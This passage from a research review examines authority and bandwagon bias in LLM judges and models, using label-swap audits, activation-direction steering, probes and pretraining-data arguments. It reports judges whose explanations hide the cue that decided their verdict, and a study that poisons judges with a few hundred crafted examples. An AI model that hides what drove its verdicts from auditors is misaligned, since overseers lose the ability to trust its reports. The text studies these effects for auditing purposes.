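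A judge's explanations can also mention a label that has no visible effect on its verdicts. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Someone auditing Qwen3 through its explanations might worry about ethnicity bias on factual questions and overlook the far greater education bias on stories.

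The format of the task may encourage such omissions. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice first and a brief reason afterwards, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. A reason can also omit the label and still be true. When both answers have some merit, a judge can truthfully praise the first for its clarity under one set of labels and the second for its detail under the other. An auditor who sees only one of these explanations cannot tell that the label mattered.

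Ye and colleagues, by contrast, observed judges openly praising answers for their citations, which were fake. Both observations can be true because the cues differ. A citation is part of the answer, so praising it can look like applying criteria such as depth and detail. A label naming the author is outside the answer. Marioriyad and colleagues asked their judges about correctness and clarity, so a judge that mentioned the label would be giving a reason it had not been asked to consider. Ye and colleagues' evidence also consists of individual cases, which show that judges sometimes mention a cue but not how often.

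Deference is easier to see when the cue is a claim about the verdict itself and the judge leaves a longer record. When a false expert note misled the two Claude judges in Brown and colleagues' tests, they had usually stated the correct conclusion before reversing it. Someone reading the full record could notice the reversal, but someone reading only a one-line reason at the end might not.

Reading explanations can therefore uncover some biases but can't rule them out. A better audit swaps the labels, keeps the answers the same and counts the verdicts that change, with repeated runs to allow for chance. It could also compare the explanations. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, do this for pairs of summaries, one by an LLM and one by older software. They show the judge no labels, then true labels, swapped labels or impressive but uninformative badges. When swapping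 the labels doesn't change the verdict, they measure how much the explanation's meaning changes and whether it moves toward the false label. This can detect a judge that picks the same summary but now justifies the choice with qualities that fit the label. Explanations also vary between runs, so this comparison needs repeated runs too.

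## What happens inside a model when it defers?

A judge's explanation may not mention the cue that decided its verdict, so some researchers examine the model's internal state. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and later layers use these lists to choose the next token. Researchers compare the lists with and without a cue to see what the cue changed, and edit them to test whether that change affects the answer.

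Two of the three main studies below tested models that answered questions themselves, and the third tested judges.

### Finding a direction and removing it

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a model reads each of two questions twice, first alone and then with a note that endorses an answer.

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
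| Question 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 7) |
| Question 2 | (3, 2) | (6, 5) |
| Average | (2, 2) | (5, 6) |

The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the activation direction for the note, v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

A researcher can add the direction to the model's state when the prompt has no note. If a new question produces the state (1, 1), adding 5v gives (4, 5). If the model then answers as though the prompt contained a note, the direction affects its behaviour and isn't only correlated with it.

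The reverse test removes the direction from a prompt that has a note, which researchers call projecting it out. For a state h, the formula is

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

where h · v measures how far the state extends along v, and α = 1 removes all of it. For question 1 with the note, h · v = 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8, so the new state is (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6).

Without the note, the model's state was (1, 2), which differs from this result. That state already had a component of 2.2 along v, so the note added only 5.8, but the formula removed all 8. Removing a direction can therefore change more than the cue's effect, and experiments need controls to rule this out.

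### Source deference and sycophancy

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested whether deferring to a source and agreeing with a user depend on the same direction. Eight models answered two-option trivia questions in a short sentence. Some prompts included the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option. In seven of the models, the note changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Qwen3.5, for example, correctly answered that the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus, but switched to Saturn when the note gave that as the answer.

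Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, changing only 0.6% of its correct answers, though the researchers could extract a usable answer from only about 77% of its replies. Some of the other models' deference may have been reasonable, since they were told in a note that the source was verified and nothing in the prompt suggested otherwise.

Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when a note said "one source" suggested it might be right, and 67% of the time when the note said a verified source stated it. All five open-weight models changed the fewest answers with the hedged note and the most with the one citing a verified source, so they weren't just repeating whatever answer the prompt suggested.

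Kumar and Chopra compared the source's note with a user's claim that read "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong option. The note raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, and the user's claim raised it by 1. For GPT-5.4, the note raised the rate by 35 points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3. A test of sycophancy alone would have missed most of this deference. The note and the user's claim had more similar effects on Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and nearly the same effect on OLMo-2.

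The researchers then found one direction for the source's note and another for the user's claim, and removed each from both kinds of prompt. The table shows how many percentage points each removal raised or lowered the rate of wrong answers.

| Model | Source direction removed: source prompts | Source direction removed: user prompts | User direction removed: source prompts | User direction removed: user prompts |
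|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2 | −65.9 | −46.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

In Qwen3.5, removing each direction mainly reduced compliance with the kind of claim it came from. Removing the source direction cut compliance with the source by 69.6 points and with the user by 16.8, while removing the user direction cut compliance with the source by 10.8 points and with the user by 41.6. GPT-OSS shows a similar pattern, but OLMo-3.1 fits less well. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did, so the matching direction had the larger effect only for agreement with the source.

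The test failed in OLMo-2, where removing the user direction had no effect on agreement with the user. Kumar and Chopra also removed a control direction, which separates the model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. This barely changed the other three models' answers but cut OLMo-2's compliance with the source by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did. The researchers therefore leave OLMo-2 out of their causal claim.

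The source and user directions are also surprisingly similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.91 in Qwen3.5 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS. At 0.995, removing one direction leaves only a tenth of the other's length. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder depends on who endorsed it. They didn't isolate the two parts, so this is a guess.

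The original prompts also differed in position and wording, as well as in speaker. The source's note came before the question, and the user's claim came after it. A second experiment controlled for this by identifying the speaker first, as either "a verified expert source" or "the user", and then quoting the same wrong claim. The researchers computed the average difference between the two versions, removed what both had in common, and added the rest to the claim's tokens.

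Shifting the state from source to user lowered compliance in all three models tested, by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5 and 30.5 in GPT-OSS. Shifting it from user to source raised compliance by similar amounts. The first shift closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. It also worked when applied in neighbouring layers, with other wordings, and with the claim in a different place.

This is better evidence than the removal test because the researchers fixed the settings in advance and used new questions. It still doesn't show that the models were responding to who spoke. The source was described as "verified" and "expert" and the user was not, so the shift may instead have changed how reliable the speaker seemed.

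Source deference and sycophancy may still be related. Adding a direction found from source notes made GPT-OSS give in to a user's repeated false claim in 91% of conversations, up from 39%. However, adding a smaller amount of the same direction lowered the rate to about 24%, and in one printed example the altered model fell into repetitive loops. Part of the rise could therefore come from damage to the model rather than deference.

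Sycophancy may have several parts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and flattering the user are functionally independent inside models.

Finding an authority direction in a model doesn't establish that the direction controls deference. Gemma-4 followed the false note on 63% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and its authority direction closely tracked how strongly the note was worded. But removing that direction lowered its rate of wrong answers only from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding it to prompts without a note changed 10.6% of correct answers in one run and 1.7% in a repeat run. The direction may represent the endorsement without controlling how Gemma-4 responds to it. Even the evidence that it represents the endorsement is mixed, because a simple classifier could barely distinguish Gemma-4's states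 with a note from those without one.

### Does the correct answer disappear?

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that deferring to a false endorsement erases the correct answer from a model's internal state, rather than leaving it there unused. They gave three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters the same kind of medical exam questions that Mammen and colleagues had used, with hints from the same four levels of expertise. On questions the models had first answered correctly, a physician's wrong hint cut accuracy to 15% for Llama 3.1, 29% for Qwen3 and 34% for Gemma 2. The same hint from a first-year student had very little effect.

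To find where the answer changed, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. It takes the state from an intermediate layer and passes it straight to the model's output step, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. The result is the probability of each answer at that point. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), which uses the same method to study sycophancy, the calculation is

P = softmax(W · Norm(h))

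where h is the intermediate state, Norm rescales it, W is the model's output matrix and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

In Gemma 2, the hint had no visible effect until layer 28, where the physician's answer sharply overtook the correct one. The change came at layer 29 in Qwen3 and at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, so "late" is a loose description. The hint may have had an earlier effect that this method can't detect, because the output step is designed to read the last layer and may misread earlier ones.

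Joswin and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state to predict which of the four options is correct. They trained the probes on prompts without hints and tested them on prompts with hints. When Gemma 2 did not follow the physician's hint, the probes still identified the correct answer almost every time. When it followed the hint, their accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A more flexible, non-linear probe also failed, so the researchers conclude that the correct answer is gone rather than stored in a different form.

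That conclusion is probably too strong. When a model answers correctly, its answer and the correct option are the same, so a probe trained on those cases can learn to predict the model's answer instead of the correct one. Such a probe would confidently pick the physician's option once the model switched to it, which would explain an accuracy well below chance. A better test would be to train the probe on states with misleading hints and check whether it recovers the correct option on new questions. The researchers also probed only the final token, so the correct answer might still be represented at earlier tokens in the prompt.

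One of the paper's own examples suggests that some knowledge does survive. Asked to reason about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma 2 correctly worked out that the urine would have low bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, high bicarbonate. In another case, Qwen3 seems to have changed the medical facts to fit the hint, treating a caramel smell as a sign of the wrong disease.

Research on majorities also suggests that deferring does not erase a model's original view. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), models that yield to a unanimous majority still represent their original premise internally. Such a model could be going along with the group without being persuaded, like some of the students in Asch's experiments. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) investigates whether conforming to be accepted differs internally from conforming because others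 may be right, but that analysis was still under way.

### Why one averaged direction worked and another didn't

Joswin and colleagues also tested whether adding a direction could reproduce the effect of the physician's hint. For each question, they subtracted the model's state without the hint from its state with the hint, then added the difference to the state without the hint. This switched 63% to 82% of the answers to the physician's option. When they instead added the average difference across all questions, at most 7% switched, no more than with a random direction. Kumar and Chopra's averaged direction, by contrast, changed 16% to 59% of correct answers in four models when they added it to prompts without a note.

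Joswin and colleagues' first result shows that the final token's state at that layer largely determines the model's decision, but not that the state contains a separate signal for authority. Subtracting one state from another and adding the difference back to the first gives the second. The model therefore continued from the state that the physician's hint had produced and, unsurprisingly, usually gave the physician's answer.

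Averaging also removes information that Joswin and colleagues' test depends on. Each hint pushes the model's state towards the option it favours, and over many questions these pushes largely cancel out. The average may still show that a physician has given an opinion, but it can't show which of the four options the physician chose.

Kumar and Chopra used questions with only two options, so anything that drew a model away from the correct answer would usually lead it to the wrong one. They also reported the layer and strength that worked best for each model. Random directions and directions based on a plain factual note had little effect, so the effect of their direction wasn't general disruption. But their direction also worked on prompts without a note, and the result doesn't explain how a signal of endorsement favours the wrong answer when nobody has endorsed either option.

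Removing a direction avoids this problem, because the prompt still names the endorsed answer. Joswin and colleagues say their results rule out simple fixes based on a single direction, but they tested only adding one. Kumar and Chopra got their strongest results by removing a direction.

The studies also disagree about whether expertise matters. Joswin and colleagues report that in *When Truth Is Overridden*, varying the stated expertise changed the rate of sycophancy by at most 4.4%. They note that the experts in that study were users who claimed expertise for themselves, often in an unrelated field, while the experts in their own study were third parties with recognised medical titles. Models may have learned to discount what users say about themselves but not what a prompt says about someone else. This would fit Kumar and Chopra's finding that most models followed a verified source more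 readily than a self-described expert.

### Directions inside judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar directions in models grading answers. Seven judges scored answers from nine benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10, with cues for seven types of bias. The researchers could examine the internal states of only three judges, and they did most of that work on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B.

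Each type of cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version. For bandwagon bias, the cue was a note stating that either most or few previous reviewers had rated the answer highly. For authority bias, the favourable version added an invented citation, and the unfavourable version inserted "[citation needed]" and a statement that no source supported the claims.

Llama scored answers 5.84 on average without a cue. An unfavourable majority lowered this to 4.28, but a favourable one also lowered it, to 5.38. The missing-citation note lowered it to 5.05, while an invented citation left it almost unchanged at 5.86. The steering experiments on these two biases used only the unfavourable versions, so they mainly explain how a judge lowers scores and provide little evidence about the higher scores that usually define authority and bandwagon bias.

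Xu and colleagues argue that the penalties are unjustified because graduate students rated the answers nearly equally with and without notes. But the students compared the two versions directly and could see that only the note had changed, while the judge was given one version at a time. In addition, the judging prompts printed in the paper contain the answer but not the question. If the judges were never given the question, relying on other reviewers' opinions was reasonable.

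The researchers collected the pairs in which an unfavourable cue had lowered an answer's score by at least two points, and compared the judge's internal states with and without the cue. The states differed mostly along a few directions. In Llama, whose states contain 4,096 numbers, the main direction explained 47% of the variation for majority claims and 42% for missing citations. Five directions together explained 89% and 86%. "The bias direction" is therefore shorthand for the most important of several. The different types of bias also became easier to tell apart in deeper layers.

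Adding the majority direction to answers with no cue shifted Llama's scores by 3.43 points, compared with 0.31 for random directions of the same size. Adding the missing-citation direction shifted them by 1.62, compared with 0.21. Subtracting each direction from answers that had the cue undid about half of the cue's effect on held-out cases. The directions can therefore control scores, but the judge may not normally use them to the same extent. The majority note shifted scores by 1.66 points, about half as much as adding the majority direction did. The researchers had added that direction at nearly the greatest strength their limits allowed.

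### Do authority and bandwagon bias have separate directions?

Xu and colleagues tested how specific each direction was to its bias by replacing it with the directions for other biases. The replacements would work as well as the original if all biases shared one direction, and no better than random directions if the biases' directions were unrelated. The table gives the shift in Llama's scores, in points.

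| Cue | Its own direction | Average of three other biases' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Unfavourable majority | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author from a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Answer described as unrevised | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The replacements fell in between, which suggests that the biases are partly shared and partly separate. The evidence for this is fairly good for majority claims but weaker for missing citations, because the 1.62 came from a direction found by a different method from the replacements. When found by the same method, the missing-citation direction shifted scores by only 0.84 at its best layer, not much more than the replacements' 0.71.

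The paper also averages over three replacements each time, so it doesn't report the specific effect of replacing the missing-citation direction with the majority direction, or the reverse. Authority and bandwagon bias could share most of their mechanism or very little of it. This would be hard to settle with these cues even by comparing them directly, because a note about missing citations isn't the opposite of an expert's endorsement.

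### Predicting which scores will be wrong

The same directions helped predict when a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor on six benchmarks and tested it on three others. Its AUC was 0.82, meaning that, given one answer that would lose at least a point and one that wouldn't, it rated the first as riskier 82% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 using the text alone.

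Some of this success may come from detecting the cue rather than predicting how the judge will respond to it. Another predictor, which only had to tell answers with an unfavourable cue from those without one, reached 0.97. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a lower score involves both tasks. They also pool all seven types of bias, so the 0.82 may not apply to authority or majority cues alone.

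### What a direction can't show about training

None of these experiments shows when a model learned to defer. Joswin and colleagues say that their models absorbed the medical hierarchy during training. They are probably right, since the prompts never explained the hierarchy, but the models could have learned it in pretraining or post-training. Like Kumar and Chopra, they examined models that had already been through both. Pretraining could have created a direction that later training strengthened, or post-training could have taught the model to act on information about sources that it had previously only stored. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to look for the same direction in the base model and test whether it already changes that model's answers.

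## Why might text from the web teach a model to defer?

Most pretraining text comes from the web, where many pages are written to persuade. If writers who quote an expert in support of a claim usually go on to accept the claim, a model trained to predict their text will learn that pattern. *BiasTrojan*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, traces the biases of LLM judges to such patterns, which it describes as common in pretraining text and "entirely undetectable by existing data-cleaning pipelines".

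The experiments in its abstract show that a model can acquire these biases from very little data, but not that ordinary judges acquired theirs from the web. The researchers trained six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on examples they wrote to concentrate the patterns, using cues, pairs of better and worse responses, and false chains of reasoning. A few hundred examples made the models biased judges, and the bias spread to other subjects and survived extensive further training. Web pages, however, rarely come as matched pairs with reasoning attached. To trace the bias to its source, researchers would have to find the patterns in a real corpus and show that changing how often they occur changes the judge's bias.

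Other papers assume the same origin. *CogBias* (2026) states that human biases are pervasively reflected in the text that models train on, and *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) cites earlier work for a similar view. For authority and bandwagon bias, the argument has four premises:

1. Web text often appeals to experts and majorities.
2. Web text accepts a claim more often when it mentions such support than when it doesn't.
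3. Training a model to predict the next token rewards it for learning this pattern.
4. The model applies the pattern when it judges answers.

### An invented corpus

In a hypothetical corpus of short passages, each passage states a claim and then either upholds or rejects it. Half of the passages mention that an expert endorses the claim. The passages uphold 90% of the endorsed claims and 60% of the others.

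In training, a model pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that ignores endorsements does best by always giving "upheld" its overall frequency, 75%. Its average penalty is then

−0.75 × log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits

A model that uses endorsements can predict 90% for endorsed claims and 60% for the rest. Its penalty averages 0.47 bits on endorsed claims and 0.97 on the others, or 0.72 overall. Using endorsements saves about 0.09 bits per passage compared with ignoring them, so training pushes the model to learn the 30-point gap.

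If only one passage in ten had an endorsement, the saving would be about 0.03 bits, but the best predictions would still be 90% and 60%. The frequency of endorsements affects how strongly training rewards the model for learning the gap, but not how large the gap should be.

Suppose a researcher uses this model as a judge and tosses a coin to decide which answers to endorse. Endorsed answers are no better than the others, but the model still rates them higher. In the corpus, an endorsement multiplied the odds that a passage would uphold a claim by six, from 1.5 to 9. If the judge gave answer A a 70% probability, applying this factor to an endorsement of B would lower that to 28%, and the judge would choose B. The model learned the pattern in the corpus correctly, and deferring fails here only because the endorsements are random. Whether this counts as an error depends on what information about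 the endorsements was available to the judge.

### Reliable sources or persuasive writing?

The 30-point gap could arise because experts mostly endorse true claims, which writers then uphold because they are true. A model could learn from such text which sources are reliable. The gap could also arise because writers quote experts to persuade readers of claims they would have upheld anyway, as when a toothpaste advertisement quotes a dentist. From that kind of text, a model could learn to imitate how persuasive writing presents people as convinced.

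The two explanations predict the same behaviour for many sources, but not for a source that is often wrong even though persuasive writers always treat it as convincing. The figures in the table are invented.

| Support for the claim | How often the claim is true | How often the text upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| A medical journal | 90% | 90% |
| A celebrity in an advertisement | 50% | 98% |

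If a model has learned how reliable different sources are, it should rate a claim lower when a celebrity endorses it, because the claim is then only 50% likely to be true, rather than 60%. A model that imitates persuasive writing should instead favour that claim, even over one from the medical journal. The advertisements alone couldn't teach a model that celebrities are often wrong. It would have to learn this from other pages that contradict the celebrities, such as test results and complaints.

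The explanations also differ on what should change a model's deference:

- **A track record.** If a prompt says that a source has usually been wrong, a model that has learned reliability should stop following it. A model that imitates persuasive writing has less reason to, since advertisements rarely mention their experts' mistakes.
- **A checkable answer.** A model that uses endorsements as evidence should ignore them once it has worked out the answer. Imitation gives it no particular reason to do so.
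- **The kind of text.** Fact-checks often quote an expert's claim in order to correct it. If the model is imitating, the same endorsement should have less effect in a prompt that reads like a fact-check than in one that reads like an advertisement.

Models differ in whether they use a source's track record. Some of the models tested by Shapira and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues took a source's accuracy into account, which fits the idea that models learn which sources are reliable. But Qwen3.8-27B didn't, and *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models' confidence didn't reflect how unreliable the evidence was. These failures don't establish that the models were imitating persuasive writing, because a model might understand reliability and fail to use it.

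The reliability explanation does not easily explain why a model would defer when it can check the answer itself. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the Claude judges often confirmed the correct result themselves and then deferred to a false expert note. A model could have learned both to check answers and to defer to experts, with the prompt determining which pattern has more influence.

### How much of the web tries to persuade?

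*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained to reproduce a larger model's labels. Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9%. The table shows some formats in which appeals to experts or majorities seem likely, and their shares after two common quality filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter selects pages that seem educational, and the DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

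| Format | Unfiltered | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge articles, as on Wikipedia | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Product pages, advertisements and reviews make up 15.6% of the unfiltered corpus. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters each cut this to about 5%. FineWeb-Edu raises the share of academic writing and knowledge articles from 6.3% to 24.9%, and DCLM raises it to 11.8%.

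This complicates *BiasTrojan*'s claim about data cleaning, because a filter can change how often a model sees appeals to authority even if it doesn't detect them. These filters remove much of the commercial persuasion and increase the share of text that cites sources for better reasons. If models learn to defer by imitating sales writing, filtering should make them less deferential. But if they learn to defer from text in which good sources support true claims, filtering could make them more deferential, though perhaps also better at choosing whom to trust.

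*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a larger collection of English web text contains about 421 billion tokens of advertising and commercial pages, 416 billion of opinion, and 695 billion of informational pages such as wikis. A document can have several labels or none, so these counts can't be treated as shares of a whole. One subcategory of informational text has 781 billion tokens, more than the informational category itself.

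They also trained a separate model of 1.7 billion parameters on each kind of text. The model trained on commercial persuasion did comparatively badly on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, while the one trained on opinion came fourth. This gives developers a reason to remove advertising but not opinion pieces, although both try to persuade. The benchmarks didn't measure deference, but researchers could test the imitation explanation fairly directly by giving these models the same endorsed claims. The explanation predicts that the model trained on advertising would defer more than the one trained on informational pages. Models this small would make poor judges, but researchers could still compare the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

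The format of a page is only a rough guide to whether it appeals to authority, since many product pages quote nobody and a blog may cite experts in every paragraph. *Lumen* (2021) counted persuasion techniques directly in a labelled collection that included news, fake news and phishing emails. Appeals to authority appeared in 71% of the texts, while appeals to what other people do or think appeared in only 7% of mainstream news. The collection isn't a representative sample of the web, but it suggests that appeals to authority are common in some of the text that models train on.

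It also suggests that an appeal to authority is weak evidence of whether a text is true. Such appeals appeared in 92% of the fake news and 88% of the news from centrist outlets. The likelihood ratio for a genuine article is 0.88 / 0.92, or about 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way. A model that learned to judge reliability from these articles would have to learn which authorities to trust, because the presence of an appeal alone wouldn't help. However, the articles were labeled as a whole, so an appeal could still be informative about a particular claim.

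Most of the judges in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark were more sensitive to majority claims than to appeals to authority. One might expect the opposite if experts appear in the news much more often than majorities. But a rarer cue can still have a larger learned effect, as in the invented corpus, so this result isn't strong evidence against an origin in pretraining. It does mean that counting appeals in a corpus can't establish how much bias the corpus should produce.

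### What happens after an endorsement?

The second premise, that writers more often accept a claim when someone has endorsed it, has the least direct evidence. None of these corpus studies counted how often writers accept a claim after someone endorses it. The pattern is very likely in advertising, where the seller chooses the endorsement. It is less certain in comment sections and political writing, where people often cite an expert to disagree with them.

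Writers also tend to cite support for claims that readers might doubt. An article about tides rarely quotes an astronomer to show that the Moon orbits the Earth. Claims without cited support therefore include many that nobody disputes, and a simple count could show that writers accept them more often than claims with cited support. A fair count would compare claims that are about equally plausible. Researchers could take passages from an open corpus, have people rate how plausible each claim is without seeing who supports it, and then record whether the writer of the passage accepts it.

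There is better evidence for a related pattern, that prominent websites are more often right. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. They asked five models to rate the authority of each page's source from its address alone, then to answer using only the highest-scoring pages. Qwen3-14B answered 58% of the questions correctly with all ten pages and 77% with only the top one. When it chose the top page by relevance instead, it got 52%. All five models did better with pages selected by authority than with every page.

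On these questions, trusting an authoritative site was good policy, so a model that learned to do so would have learned something true. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects prone to misinformation and mixed prominent sites with obscure ones, which made choosing the right source matter more than usual. With 120 questions, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

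### What can models learn about sources?

Models encode a good deal of information about which sites are prominent. Yao and colleagues measured authority with PageRank, which ranks a site highly if other important sites link to it. They gave models lists of ten sites to rank. Qwen3-32B's best ranking from the names alone had a correlation of about 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones.

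All five models had been through post-training, but they probably learned most of what they know about websites' standing in pretraining, because later training is unlikely to cover thousands of individual sites. The models were also better at ranking basketball players and films by fame than at ranking songs. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining text contains more about players and films.

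Showing the models some text from each site usually made their rankings worse. When Qwen3-32B scored a whole list at once, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63. The models apparently recognised prominent sites by name rather than relying on an authoritative style. This fits learned knowledge of sources better than imitation of persuasive writing, but the rankings measure fame. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected academic blog can have a lower PageRank than a news aggregator. In that case, a model that had learned only which sources are famous would trust the wrong one.

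In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether ordinary next-token training can teach a model to trust one source over another. They gave famous people made-up names and fine-tuned a base model, Pythia, on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings that stood for its source, and one source was always right while the other was always wrong. The model could learn which source was reliable only from separate questions and answers in the training data, such as one stating that xyz was a queen.

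The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new names from both sources, this time all correct and with no questions or answers. The model answered questions about the new names better when the definitions had come from the reliable source. Nothing in the second round rewarded it for favouring that source, so it had learned to do so from the first round.

The experiments also varied how reliable the sources were. When each source was right half the time, the model ignored the source and learned the definitions that fitted the questions and answers. When the good source was right 95% of the time and the bad one 5%, the model absorbed the good source's occasional false definitions more than the bad source's occasional true ones, even though the questions and answers showed which definitions were correct. This looks much like authority bias, because the source's reputation outweighed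 direct evidence. The bias came from learning which source was reliable, without any persuasive writing.

The experiment supports the third premise, but its setup differs greatly from a judge reading a prompt. The data was artificial, the differences were small, and the effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. In one test, the model learned more from a source it had never seen than from the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. The effect also concerns what a model learns during training. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt instead, the model used them, but the effect didn't occur. A judge sees the cue in its prompt, so to defer to it, the judge would need to have learned something beyond what this experiment shows.

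### Does the pattern carry over to judging?

Some evidence against the argument comes from models reading real web pages. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, contentious questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each question came with one passage arguing for yes and one arguing for no. A passage's win rate was the share of its comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it.

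The researchers then had another model edit the passages, and compared each edit with just adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it, while adding a line that said the text was about the question raised it substantially. Relevance affected the models' choices far more than features that make text credible to people. If web text had taught the models to accept whatever comes with references, adding references should have raised the win rate.

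These models date from 2023 or earlier, but the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study also tended to mark down answers with citations. A more important limitation is that Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and page headings, so the models often couldn't tell where a passage came from. Their result is evidence against learned deference to references, but much weaker evidence about deference to a named site or expert.

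They also found that when a model rated how convincing passages were, its ratings poorly predicted which ones would change its answers. A pattern can therefore affect how a model answers questions without affecting how it grades, and perhaps the reverse. This weakens the fourth premise, that what a model learned by predicting text also governs its verdicts.

Xu and colleagues' judging results only partly fit the argument. A judge could plausibly learn from web text to lower its scores in response to unfavourable cues, since Wikipedia editors mark unsupported claims with "[citation needed]". But if the argument is right, favourable cues should also raise scores. In the results, an invented citation made almost no difference, and a favourable majority lowered scores.

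Judges may instead respond mainly to what they already believe. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bare assertion of the judge's own view scored higher than a well-crafted argument for the opposing view. Judges also inflated the scores of arguments they had identified as weak. If a judge's own opinion matters more than persuasive form, imitation of persuasive writing can't explain most of its verdicts. An endorsement could still decide the verdict when the judge has no firm opinion. Zahraei and colleagues found that preference training greatly strengthened the bias toward prior beliefs, whereas *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes the cognitive biases it tested mainly to pretraining.

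### A bias that people don't seem to share

Language models have some biases with no obvious human counterpart, unlike authority and bandwagon bias, which are easy to attribute to human text because people have them too. *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a forum post, describes asking a small Llama 2 chat model whether short film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model classified all of the positive reviews correctly but only 15% of the negative ones.

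The model seemed to favour the label B itself, rather than positive answers or the last option. It favoured "(B) Negative" when the researchers swapped the labels, and it still favoured B when they listed option B above option A. Changing the labels to P and N raised its accuracy on negative reviews to 96%, but accuracy on positive reviews fell to 75%. According to the post, people aren't known to prefer options labelled B.

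A commenter who used to tutor students for exams suggested that the model learned from its training text to imitate the people who write tests rather than the people who take them. The commenter had always told students to guess B when they had no idea, and recalled a 2002 state test on which 38% of the correct answers were B. One remembered test is weak evidence, but the suggestion shows that a corpus can contain a pattern that isn't a bias in any reader's judgment. A bias can therefore come from pretraining text without resembling a human one, and the fact that authority bias resembles a human bias is only weak evidence of where it came from.

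The commenter's explanation also shows how easy it is to find a plausible origin for a bias after discovering it. If models had turned out to distrust experts, one could have pointed to web pages that attack experts. The pretraining argument would be more convincing if researchers used it to predict biases before testing for them. They could measure how much more often text in a corpus supports claims endorsed by each of many kinds of source than similar claims without an endorsement. They could then test whether a base model trained on that corpus defers most to the sources with the largest gaps. Including sources that are popular but often wrong would help show whether the model had learned which sources are reliable or was imitating how people are persuaded.

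## Do experiments trace the biases to pretraining or to later training?

Base models already give more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's, so some deference to authority exists before post-training. Post-training makes it much stronger in some models and barely changes it in others. There is hardly any evidence about majority claims, and no experiment has traced either bias to particular passages of web text.

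### Biases that appeared after tuning

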